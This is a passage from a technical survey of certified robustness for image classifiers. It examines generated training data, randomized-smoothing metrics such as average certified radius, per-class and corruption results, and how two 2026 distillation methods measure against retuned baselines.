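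The figures with generated images are slightly inflated because Altstidl and colleagues report the best result across several dataset sizes. This might account for a few tenths of a point out of more than four.

Extra data can also change which settings are best. SortNet, a network built for ℓ∞ certificates, had a certified accuracy at 8/255 of 39.72% with dropout (randomly switching off neurons in training) and 37.44% without it. With generated images, its accuracy was higher without dropout, at 41.78% against 41.32%. The images do not help every family of methods. Performance became much worse when Altstidl and colleagues tried them with the IBP-based method of De Palma and colleagues.

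*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result with generated images and argues that robustness needs more capacity and data than ordinary training. Its network has 49 million parameters and certifies 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for its predecessor, LiResNet. Both networks had the same size and used generated images, but the newer one had a better image generator, a different layer and other changes to training, so the eight-point improvement does not measure what generated data adds.

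### Gains from data against gains from layers

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, list results for seven layers that all trained with generated images. The figures come from a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues that introduced one of the seven, BRO. Four of the layers also appear in the equal-time comparison:

| Layer | Equal time, 24 hours, real images only | With generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
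| SOC | 66.3 | 78.2 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 76.4 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 76.8 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 77.7 |

The gap between the best and the worst of the four falls from 5.2 points to 1.8, and Cayley moves from last place to second. BRO scores highest of all seven at 78.3%, 0.1 points above SOC.

The next table lists the cleaner measurements of each effect. The comparison of SOC and LOT comes from *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022), which tested both layers in the same 20-layer network.

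| Change | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCOP to Cayley, small network | 58.29 | 59.16 | 0.87 |
| SOC to LOT, without shortcut connections | 61.87 | 62.14 | 0.27 |
| SOC to LOT, with shortcut connections | 61.76 | 63.54 | 1.78 |
| Generated images, GloroNet, 2,400 epochs | 65.21 | 68.12 | 2.91 |
| Generated images, LOT, 600 epochs | 64.39 | 69.05 | 4.66 |
| Generated images, BRO, 68 million parameters | 70.6 | 78.3 | 7.7 |

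In every row, adding data produced a larger gain than changing the layer. The main counterevidence is the equal-time comparison, where the best and worst layers differ by as much as LOT gains from generated images.

The rest of the training recipe matters at least as much. Using LOT with generated images, Altstidl and colleagues certified 69.05%, while Lai and colleagues certified 76.4%. Boissin and colleagues put AOC, which is built largely from the 2019 layer BCOP, into a LiResNet recipe with extra images and certified 75.0%. That is 3.1 points below the 78.1% that Hu, Leino and colleagues reached, with little tuning of AOC for the recipe.

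### Matching in the newest papers

Recent papers are better at labelling extra data than at matching network sizes. Boissin and colleagues list parameter counts and mark every result that used extra images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson give results with and without generated images in separate tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

LipNeXt, their network, replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features and keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. They say that its smaller version beats earlier work by clear margins at a similar size. These are the results without generated images, with natural accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it:

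| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BRONet | 68–75 million | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 / 71.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 | 42.5 / 32.0 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 |

The claim holds on TinyImageNet, where the small version certifies 3.0 points more. On CIFAR-10 it leads by 0.6 points, which another seed could reverse, and its natural accuracy is slightly lower. Most of the large version's lead on CIFAR-10 comes with four times the parameters. The paper lists no small LipNeXt with generated images. The versions it does list, with 256 and 512 million parameters, certify 79.2% and 81.7%, against 78.3% for the 68-million-parameter BRO network.

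The networks differ more in size on ImageNet. Without generated images, LipNeXt reaches 40.3% certified accuracy with one billion parameters and 41.2% with two billion. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reaches 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. The generated images therefore add 3.1 points, about as much as the gap between BRONet and LipNeXt when neither uses them.

The comparison between LipNeXt and BRONet is less lopsided than their parameter counts suggest. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, and BRONet takes 10.5. LipNeXt is faster partly because it can train with low-precision numbers. Training a billion parameters that quickly is a real advance, but Brau and colleagues warn that the low precision also makes the Lipschitz bound depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

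Copied figures are inconsistent here too. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list the largest SLL network at 64.8%, while Boissin and colleagues and the appendix by Prach and colleagues list it at 65.8%. The papers also differ on who used extra data. Boissin and colleagues list LiResNet's 35.0% on ImageNet with extra images and 86 million parameters, while Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list it with no generated images and 51 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson are probably right, since Hu and Fredrikson also developed LiResNet.

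Estimates of the gain from extra data also differ. Brau and colleagues put the gain from generated images at up to 8 points. They also cite a finding from Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 50,000 to a million images would add more than 20 points, several times the gain Altstidl and colleagues measured.

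The October 2026 survey does not rank the layers, on the grounds that the best choice depends on memory, compute, architecture and radius. It refers readers to the 2024 equal-time comparison, which Brau co-wrote. That comparison predates BRO, AOC and LipNeXt and used no generated images.

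## Measures other than certified accuracy at one radius

Certified accuracy at one radius sorts test images into two groups, certified and not certified. It doesn't distinguish an image that stays safe at ten times the radius from one that barely passes, or an image with a known adversarial perturbation from one on which the verifier ran out of time. It also doesn't show which images fail, how long training and certification take, or how the network handles changes outside the perturbation ball. Researchers use other measures to fill these gaps, but some of these measures have led to worse comparisons than certified accuracy.

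### The gap between attacks and proofs

For the *CTBENCH* network trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gap between adversarial accuracy (67.69%) and certified accuracy (64.41%) is 328 test images. A stronger attack would shrink the gap by lowering adversarial accuracy, and a stronger verifier would shrink it by raising certified accuracy. Only the stronger attack would reveal that the network is less robust than it looked. The two figures don't show how many of the 328 images have adversarial examples that the attack missed and how many are robust but not yet proven so.

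The gap is therefore a poor way to score a network. A network that always gives the same answer has no gap, and IBP has the smallest gap of the six certified methods but the fewest certified images.

Comparing the ranges between the two accuracies is more useful, since each network's true share of robust test images lies within its range. IBP's range, 55.99% to 56.10%, is entirely below MTL-IBP's, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust on these images. STAPS's range, 64.21% to 66.09%, overlaps with MTL-IBP's, so either of those two networks could be more robust.

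The upper end depends on the attack, and Mao and colleagues used two. They tested adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and certified networks with PGD plus their verifier's built-in counterexample search. They describe the two as similar in strength, with the verifier's search slightly stronger on certified networks. A small lead in adversarial accuracy for one family over the other could come from this difference.

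### Certified accuracy at several radii

A curve of certified accuracy against radius shows how quickly a network's certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. For interval-trained networks, each point on the curve requires a separate run of the verifier. Lipschitz-bounded and smoothed networks provide a certified radius for each image, so a single run gives the whole curve.

For randomized smoothing, let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If all other classes together count as one rival, the formula for the certified ℓ2 radius simplifies to

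r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The program estimates p_A from N noisy copies and uses a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most α. Even if the network assigns all N copies to the same class, this bound is only α^(1/N). With the usual values, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so no image can get a radius larger than 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.95, so certified accuracy falls to zero before a radius of 1 for any network.

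Many papers on smoothing reduce the curve to its average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. This equals the area under the curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, a paper first posted in 2024, argue that the field should stop using it. Their results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 include these, with certified accuracies in percent:

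| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

SmoothAdv adds adversarial attacks to training with noise, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues built the last method to test their argument. ACR rises from top to bottom, but certified accuracy at radius 0 falls. Someone who needs a guarantee at radius 0.25 would have little reason to prefer any of the newer methods.

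### A constant classifier with a large average radius

Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can reach any average certified radius (ACR). For every target M and every α, some classifier that always predicts the same class has an ACR above M with confidence at least 1 − α, provided that the number of samples N is large enough.

The proof is short. In a dataset with K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the images. A classifier that always names this class is right on those images, and noise never changes its answer, so p_A = 1. Each of them gets the capped radius, and therefore

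ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. (The sample size printed in the proof has its numerator and denominator swapped. It should be at least ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).)

On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier correctly classifies 10% of the test images. With the usual N and α, its ACR is 0.1 × 3.81σ, or about 0.38σ. At σ = 1 this is 0.38, below the 0.534 of plain training with Gaussian noise. But noise doesn't change a constant classifier's accuracy, so σ can be arbitrarily large. At σ = 2.25 its ACR is 0.86, above the paper's best CIFAR-10 result of 0.844.

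In practice, ACR's dependence on σ is a bigger weakness than its dependence on N, because doubling the cap by sampling alone would take about 500 trillion noisy copies of each image. Papers usually compare methods at the same σ, which keeps the constant classifier from being competitive on CIFAR-10, but an ACR reported without its σ means very little.

The number of samples can still change a ranking. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always gives the same answer, and the other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9.

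| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, always right with p_A = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of copies increases, the classifier with the higher ACR changes twice. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. At 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the classifier that is always right.

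For real networks, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) found that cutting N from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the average radius on CIFAR-10 by about 20%. The paper presents this as a modest loss for using a tenth of the samples. That is true for a user, but the loss is large when comparing methods, since SmoothAdv's ACR in the table above is only 10% below that of CAT-RS.

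### Easy images count for more

ACR also gives very unequal weight to improvements on different images. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the image is still misclassified.

The reason is that Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1. Its slope is 2.5 at p_A = 0.5 and more than 3,000 at the cap. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) contrasts this with a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant, where the radius rises only linearly with the probability. The paper also points out that the radius depends on how the confidence interval is built. Bounding every class separately means dividing α by the number of classes, which makes each interval wider and the certified radius smaller. Two papers can therefore report different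 average radii for the same network even with the same N and α.

Training methods don't optimise ACR directly, so Sun and colleagues checked whether ACR had still influenced their design. On CIFAR-10, they compared the distribution of p_A for networks trained with newer methods and with Gaussian noise only. The newer networks had more images with p_A close to 1, but also more with p_A close to 0. During training with Gaussian noise, easy images (those with p_A above 0.5) produced gradients 0.45 times as large as hard ones, so training concentrated on the hard images. With CAT-RS, the easy images' gradients were 4.28 times as large as the hard ones'.

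They then tried to raise ACR by deliberately neglecting hard images, with three changes to plain training with Gaussian noise. Partway through training, they discarded the images with a p_A below 0.4 or 0.5. They showed the network images with a large certified radius more often. They also replaced the random noise with noise of the same length that an attack had turned towards a misclassification, which lets the network keep learning from images it already classifies easily.

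The deliberately lopsided method had an average ACR over three runs of 0.561 at σ = 0.25, 0.759 at σ = 0.5 and 0.843 at σ = 1. CAT-RS, the best existing method, has 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815, so the lopsided method matches it at the two lower noise levels and clearly beats it at the highest. On ImageNet, the same approach achieved 85% to 97% of the best existing method's gain over Gaussian noise.

In the ablation at σ = 0.25, discarding hard images (9% of the training set) raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515. Accuracy at radius 0 barely changed, from 81.3% to 81.2%, and certified accuracy rose at every other radius tested. Most of the method's loss at radius 0 came with the attacked noise, which on its own lowered accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1, where the method discarded 42% of the images, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 4.7 points.

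The gains in ACR are also real. At radius 1.5 in the table above, certified accuracy rises from 9.4% to 29.0%. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress, but they object to calling a method better in general when it is worse at small radii. They surveyed 13 smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten claimed state-of-the-art results, and seven of those relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

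### Reporting the distribution of p_A

For a fixed N and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. When N or α may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N. One network is then better than another only if it has a larger share of images above each threshold from 0.5 to 1.

With this distribution, anyone can work out certified accuracy for another sampling budget without running the network. Suppose a user's small device can process only 100 noisy copies, and the user accepts α = 0.01. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. Sun and colleagues' network reaches this on 31.6% of test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies.

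The conversion also works in reverse, so old results remain usable. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1, or a p_A of about 0.84. CAT-RS certifies 50.5% of images at this radius, so p_A is above 0.84 for about half of them.

The distribution has pitfalls of its own:

- p_A has to refer to the correct class. The formal definition in the paper uses the most likely class, and by that definition a constant classifier would score 1 on every image.
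- Two distributions are comparable only at the same σ, since the same p_A gives four times the radius at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.25.
- Often neither network wins. At σ = 0.5, the network with the highest ACR is the worst of all those tested for thresholds below 0.75.

Reporting the best result over all σ avoids the second problem but creates another, because the resulting curve may not belong to any single network. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested an existing classifier on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. The best accuracy was 86.6% at radius 0, using σ = 0.25, and 28.6% at radius 1, using σ = 0.5. Their own system, which chooses σ for each image, reached 68.3% and 19.9% at those radii with the same classifier. A user who needs one system for all radii should expect accuracies closer to these than to the combined curve.

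Papers published since the critique have followed it only in part. Sun, Mao and Vechev themselves list certified accuracy by radius in their main comparisons and leave out ACR and the distribution of p_A. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from the distribution of p_A but integrates over it to get an average certified radius.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy by radius and the median certified radius. A few very easy inputs affect the median less than the mean, but the cap on the certified radius can determine the median completely. With 200 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the cap is 1.826σ. One of the paper's networks has medians of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All three equal the cap, so they reflect the noise level and the number of samples and give no further information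 about the network.

### Unstable neurons, tightness and neuron use

*CTBENCH* also measures properties of the networks themselves. One is the share of unstable neurons, those that can switch state inside the perturbation ball. The table gives the lower bound from 50 sampled points and the upper bound from IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in percent:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons, lower bound | Unstable neurons, upper bound |
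| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 55.99 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| TAPS | 61.27 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 1.37 | 2.82 |
| STAPS | 64.21 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 1.53 | 3.42 |

Fewer unstable neurons make a proof easier, since branch and bound splits on these neurons. But the networks with higher certified accuracy here tend to have more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Between families of methods, higher certified accuracy instead goes with fewer unstable neurons. Standard training leaves the most, and on MNIST at 0.1 an IBP network has about a third as many as an adversarially trained one. The share of unstable neurons helps predict how hard verification will be, but it can't rank certified training methods.

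Propagation tightness is close to 1 when IBP's intervals are almost exact. Mao and colleagues found a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy at the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the best networks had a tightness close to 0. They found no clear relation at the large radii, where networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy falls steeply once the interval bounds have too little influence on training, so low tightness is not a goal in itself, even at small radii. The perfect correlation was measured only on networks already tuned for certified accuracy, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a network's tightness fell further.

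Neuron use, the share of neurons that an unperturbed image activates, has no consistent relation to certified accuracy. A standard network activates 43% of its neurons on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP activate fewer neurons than IBP at the small radius but more at the large one. On CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more neurons active at the large radius, although adversarial training did. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that certified training still wastes capacity when the radius is large. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that activating more neurons would raise certified accuracy.

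### Images that every method fails on

Two networks with the same certified accuracy may succeed on different images. Mao and colleagues compared the overlap between their six certified networks with the overlap expected if the networks failed independently. Counts in the table are out of 10,000 images.

| Benchmark | Certified by none | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
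| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, each of the six networks leaves about 6% of the images uncertified. If the failures were independent, the chance that all six fail on the same image would be about 0.06⁶, or one in 20 million. In fact, all six fail on 452 images. Mao and colleagues conclude that some images may be intrinsically harder than others, and suggest that training could present easy images first.

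Independence is a weak baseline, though. Any two reasonable classifiers tend to fail on the same blurred or ambiguous images, and an image counts as a failure here even if the network misclassifies it without perturbation. At 8/255, where these networks have natural accuracies of about 50%, such errors must account for a large part of the 5,206. A stricter test would compare the overlap between two methods with the overlap between two seeds of the same method. If the overlaps were equal, the choice of method would have no visible effect on which images fail.

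The six networks do not all certify the same images. At 8/255, the best network certifies 35.41% of images, but 47.94% are certified by at least one of the six. At 2/255, the figures are 64.41% and 76.50%. The second figure at each radius is the upper limit for any scheme that picks one of the six networks for each image.

### Corrupted images

A certificate covers small changes that an adversary makes to each pixel. In practice, images are more likely to have blur, noise or poor lighting. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 such corruptions to MNIST images, and on a similarly corrupted version of CIFAR-10. None of the networks was trained on these corruptions.

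On MNIST-C, certified training did better than standard training on most corruptions, but like adversarial training, it failed on changes in brightness. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with an added stripe. Across both datasets, certified and adversarial training helped most with local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, and did worse than standard training on brightness and contrast. This makes sense because brightening an image by a tenth of the pixel range shifts every pixel by more than three times the larger radius used in training on CIFAR-10.

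A higher certified accuracy did not reliably go with better results on corrupted images, so one can't stand in for the other.

The scores also need careful reading, because Mao and colleagues divide accuracy on corrupted images by natural accuracy. This hardly matters on MNIST, where every network has a natural accuracy of about 99%, but on CIFAR-10 it can reverse the ranking of two networks. The IBP network for 8/255 has a natural accuracy of 48.51% and would have a ratio of 1 if corruption did not reduce its accuracy. A standard network with 91.27% natural accuracy would classify just as many corrupted images correctly with a ratio of 0.53. Plain accuracy on the corrupted images is therefore the better figure for someone choosing a network.

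### Certified accuracy by class

An average over all classes can also hide a class with almost no guarantees. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports a large gap between classes for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks at radius 8/255 succeeded on 34.3% of the car images and 82.7% of the cat images, so no verifier could certify more than 17.3% of the cat images at that radius. With ordinary training and no attack, the errors are 1.8% for cars and 11.3% for cats. In the same paper, a smoothed classifier had high certified error on cats and dogs and low certified error on cars and ships.

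Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, give figures for the worst class. These are certified accuracies in percent for two smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5:

| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian noise, overall | Gaussian noise, worst class | SmoothAdv, overall | SmoothAdv, worst class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
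| 0.12 | 59.4 | 36 | 59.6 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 26 | 54.0 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 14 | 45.4 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 23.4 | 2 | 31.0 | 2 |

At radius 1, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy is 7.6 points higher overall but no higher in the worst class. This fits Sun and colleagues' argument that the newer training methods gain mainly on easy images.

But each class has only 50 test images here, so 2% is a single image. The lowest of ten noisy scores is also biased downwards. If every class had a true certified accuracy of 40%, the worst of ten samples of 50 images would still score about 29% on average. Some of the disparity in the table is therefore noise, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 23.4% and 2%.

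Jin and colleagues reduce the disparity with a penalty on the network's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for another. With Gaussian noise and σ = 0.5, this raised worst-class accuracy at radius 0.25 from 26% to 34% and left overall accuracy at 54.6%. At radius 1, worst-class accuracy rose from 2% to 4%, a difference of one image.

Their test on TinyImageNet has a further problem, because they picked the worst class by the original network's performance and then compared both networks on that class. Part of the original network's low score may be bad luck that a retrained network would not share, so the retrained network would tend to score higher even if the penalty had no effect.

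*GF-Score* (2026) proposes a score for differences between classes that can be computed without retraining or attacks. A simpler first step for interval-trained networks would be to measure certified accuracy for each class. *CTBENCH* doesn't split its results by class, but Mao and colleagues released the networks. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at a certified accuracy of 35%, the standard error for a class would be 1.5 points, compared with nearly 7 points with 50 images.

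### Time and combined scores

Training time matters to anyone repeating an experiment, but it is hard to compare across papers because it depends on the hardware. Counting operations avoids this problem. If one step of standard training takes time T, then by Mao and colleagues' count a step takes 2T with IBP, 4T with CROWN-IBP using loss fusion, and (M + 2)T with SABR or MTL-IBP, where M is the number of attack steps including restarts.

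These counts can be far from the measured times. At 8/255, SABR runs 10 attack steps with three restarts, so M is 30 and a training step should take 16 times as long as with IBP, but training took about four times as long. The measured hours are a better guide to how long a user's training will take, provided the methods ran on the same machine.

Certification time can also mislead, because a network that misclassifies many images gives the verifier fewer images to check. Dividing the total time by the number of certified images partly corrects for this. At 2/255, IBP took about 23 seconds per certified image and MTL-IBP took about 42.

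Smoothing requires more computation for every new image. Sun, Mao and Vechev report that certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 14.1 seconds with standard smoothing and 22.6 seconds with their system, using 10,000 noisy copies on one GPU.

Some researchers combine natural and certified accuracy in a single score, such as the sum that De Palma and colleagues used for tuning. Kaulen and colleagues note that most papers don't disclose what they tuned for.

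The sum of natural and certified accuracy works tolerably at small radii but fails at large ones. At 8/255, MTL-IBP has the highest sum of the six certified *CTBENCH* networks, 54.28 + 35.41 = 89.69. A standard CNN7 has a natural accuracy of 91.27%, so it scores higher even with no certified images, and anyone choosing by the sum would pick the network without guarantees.

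## Checking a new method's claim against its baselines

To judge a new method's lead, a reader has to know where each baseline figure came from. These questions cover the main ways in which such a comparison can be unfair:

| Condition | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Radius and scale | Do both results use the same norm, radius and pixel scale? |
| Network | Do both use the same architecture at the same width? |
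| Data | Did either method train on extra or generated images? |
| Epochs | Did both train for equally long, counting any helper network? |
| Verifier | Are the verifier, time limit and hardware the same? |
| Tuning | Did the baseline get as many trials as the new method? |
| Seeds | Are both figures averages, or both single runs? |
| Validation data | Did the researchers choose settings without using the test images? |
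| Trade-off | Does the comparison cover more than one balance of natural and certified accuracy? |

Two papers from 2026 are useful test cases because they share an idea and report small leads over strong baselines.

### Learning from a network that verifiers cannot certify

Both papers use knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. They use an adversarially trained teacher because of its high natural and adversarial accuracy. Verifiers can prove almost nothing about such a network, but an interval term in the student's loss keeps the student verifiable.

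*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, February 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for differences between the student's and the teacher's features, the activations that feed the last layer. Suppose one of the student's features is 1.0 at the attack point and has the IBP interval [0, 3]. CC-Dist shrinks the interval towards 1.0, and with α = 0.5 it becomes [0.5, 2.0]. If the teacher's value on the unperturbed image is 1.2, the farther end is 0.8 away and the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. With α = 0.01 the interval is only [0.99, 1.02] and the penalty is 0.044, so the student mainly has to match the teacher at the attack point.

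De Palma trained each method six times and gives 95% confidence intervals. The table shows the averages as natural / certified accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

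The confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255. The method works only with a robust teacher. With a teacher from standard training, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June, introduced AD-CERT. It keeps the formula of MTL-IBP but replaces the adversarial loss:

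L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher, student) + α · L_IBP

The KL term measures how far the student's class probabilities at the attack point are from the teacher's on the unperturbed image. If the teacher gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, the term is smallest when the student's cat logit exceeds its dog logit by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The ordinary adversarial loss has no such stopping point and always rewards a larger margin. AD-CERT's developers suggest that this makes training smoother. They report the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all five standard benchmarks, including 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. (Their conclusion drops the restriction to ReLU networks, although their own results table has SortNet ahead at 8/255, with 40.39% against 35.84%.)

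### The questions applied

De Palma compares CC-Dist with baselines rerun in the same code and with figures copied from *CTBENCH* and other papers. The AD-CERT paper copies most of its baseline figures from *CTBENCH* and takes CC-Dist's from De Palma. It also reports its own rerun of CC-Dist. The table covers the main comparison in each paper.

| Condition | CC-Dist against rerun CC-IBP | AD-CERT against copied figures |
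| --- | --- | --- |
| Radius and scale | same | same |
| Network | CNN7 for both | CNN7, except SortNet |
| Data | same, no extra images | same, no extra images |
| Epochs | same, plus a teacher | same as *CTBENCH*, plus a teacher |
| Verifier | OVAL, 600 seconds for both | α,β-CROWN against mostly MN-BaB, both up to 1,000 seconds |
| Tuning | mostly shared settings, but a choice of teachers | adjusted by hand from MTL-IBP's *CTBENCH* settings |
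| Seeds | six runs each | one run, with three at 8/255 |
| Validation data | none | none |
| Trade-off | one setting, plus a sweep of the penalty's weight | one setting, plus a sweep of α |

De Palma's reruns are the strongest evidence in either paper because they use the same code with the penalty switched off, which comes close to isolating the teacher's contribution. De Palma also improved the baseline. With a smaller α, CC-IBP reached 41.28% natural and 26.53% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 38.71% and 26.18% for the best related loss in the 2023 paper that introduced MTL-IBP. CC-Dist's gain in natural accuracy would have looked twice as large against that older result.

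The new method's remaining advantage over CC-IBP in this comparison is its teacher. De Palma trained several teachers, with different penalties and training lengths, and kept the one whose student performed best on the test images. There was no equivalent selection for CC-IBP. The teacher also adds about 17% to the training time on CIFAR-10 and 70% on TinyImageNet, which could have been used for more epochs or trials of CC-IBP.

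De Palma compares the copied figures with the first of the six runs instead of the average. That is reasonable when the copied figures are from single runs, but it affects close results. On TinyImageNet, the first run certifies 27.88%, which is 0.15 points above the *CTBENCH* result for MTL-IBP, while the six-run average is 0.12 points below it.

De Palma also compares CC-Dist's gains with those of earlier papers. At 2/255, the listed gain in certified accuracy is 0.92 points for CC-Dist and 0.87 for SABR, but SABR's gain is over the best earlier method, while CC-Dist's is over the rerun of CC-IBP. Over MTL-IBP's 64.41%, the best certified result then available, CC-Dist gains 0.02 points on average, along with 2.77 points of natural accuracy.

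AD-CERT's developers built their method into the *CTBENCH* library, which removes most differences in code and schedule between it and the copied baselines. They also tested four different teachers at 8/255. AD-CERT's certified accuracy ranged from 35.21% to 35.84%, and the main results use the highest figure. This 0.63-point range is about twice AD-CERT's lead over the copied CC-Dist figure.

A discrepancy between two tables shows how small these margins are. AD-CERT has 79.21% natural accuracy at 2/255 in both, but its certified accuracy is 65.08% in the main results and 65.20% in a second table with the same settings. If both rows describe the same network, the verifier proved 12 more images robust in one run than in the other. Different hardware could explain this, since the team ran most verification on slices of an A100 GPU but sometimes used a whole A100 or H100 for harder settings.

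### The leads against retuned baselines

Both teams had access to the *CTBENCH* results, but not to the wider search by Kaulen and colleagues, which appeared in June 2026, four months after CC-Dist and in the same month as AD-CERT. The next table adds the retuned CNN7 networks from that search. CC-Dist is meant to improve both natural and certified accuracy, so its baseline is the retuned network with the most similar trade-off between the two. AD-CERT's main claim is about certified accuracy, so its baseline is the retuned network with the highest certified accuracy. CC-Dist's own results are averages over six runs. Each cell gives natural / certified accuracy in percent.

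| New method and benchmark | New result | Best copied baseline | Retuned baseline | The lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 / 64.43 | MTL-IBP, 78.82 / 64.41 | SABR, 81.96 / 64.11 | shrinks to a draw |
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 / 35.05 | MTL-IBP, 54.28 / 35.41 | SABR, 54.93 / 34.96 | shrinks to a draw |
| CC-Dist, TinyImageNet | 43.86 / 27.61 | MTL-IBP, 35.97 / 27.73 | SABR, 42.10 / 27.42 | shrinks, but holds for natural accuracy |
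| AD-CERT, MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25 / 98.53 | TAPS, 99.16 / 98.52 | none | cannot be judged |
| AD-CERT, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85 / 93.98 | TAPS, 98.56 / 93.95 | IBP, 98.52 / 94.00 | disappears |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | CC-Dist, 81.55 / 64.60 | MTL-IBP, 79.10 / 64.61 | holds at 0.47 points, within seed noise |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | CC-Dist, 55.13 / 35.52 | MTL-IBP, 51.87 / 35.74 | shrinks to 0.10 points |
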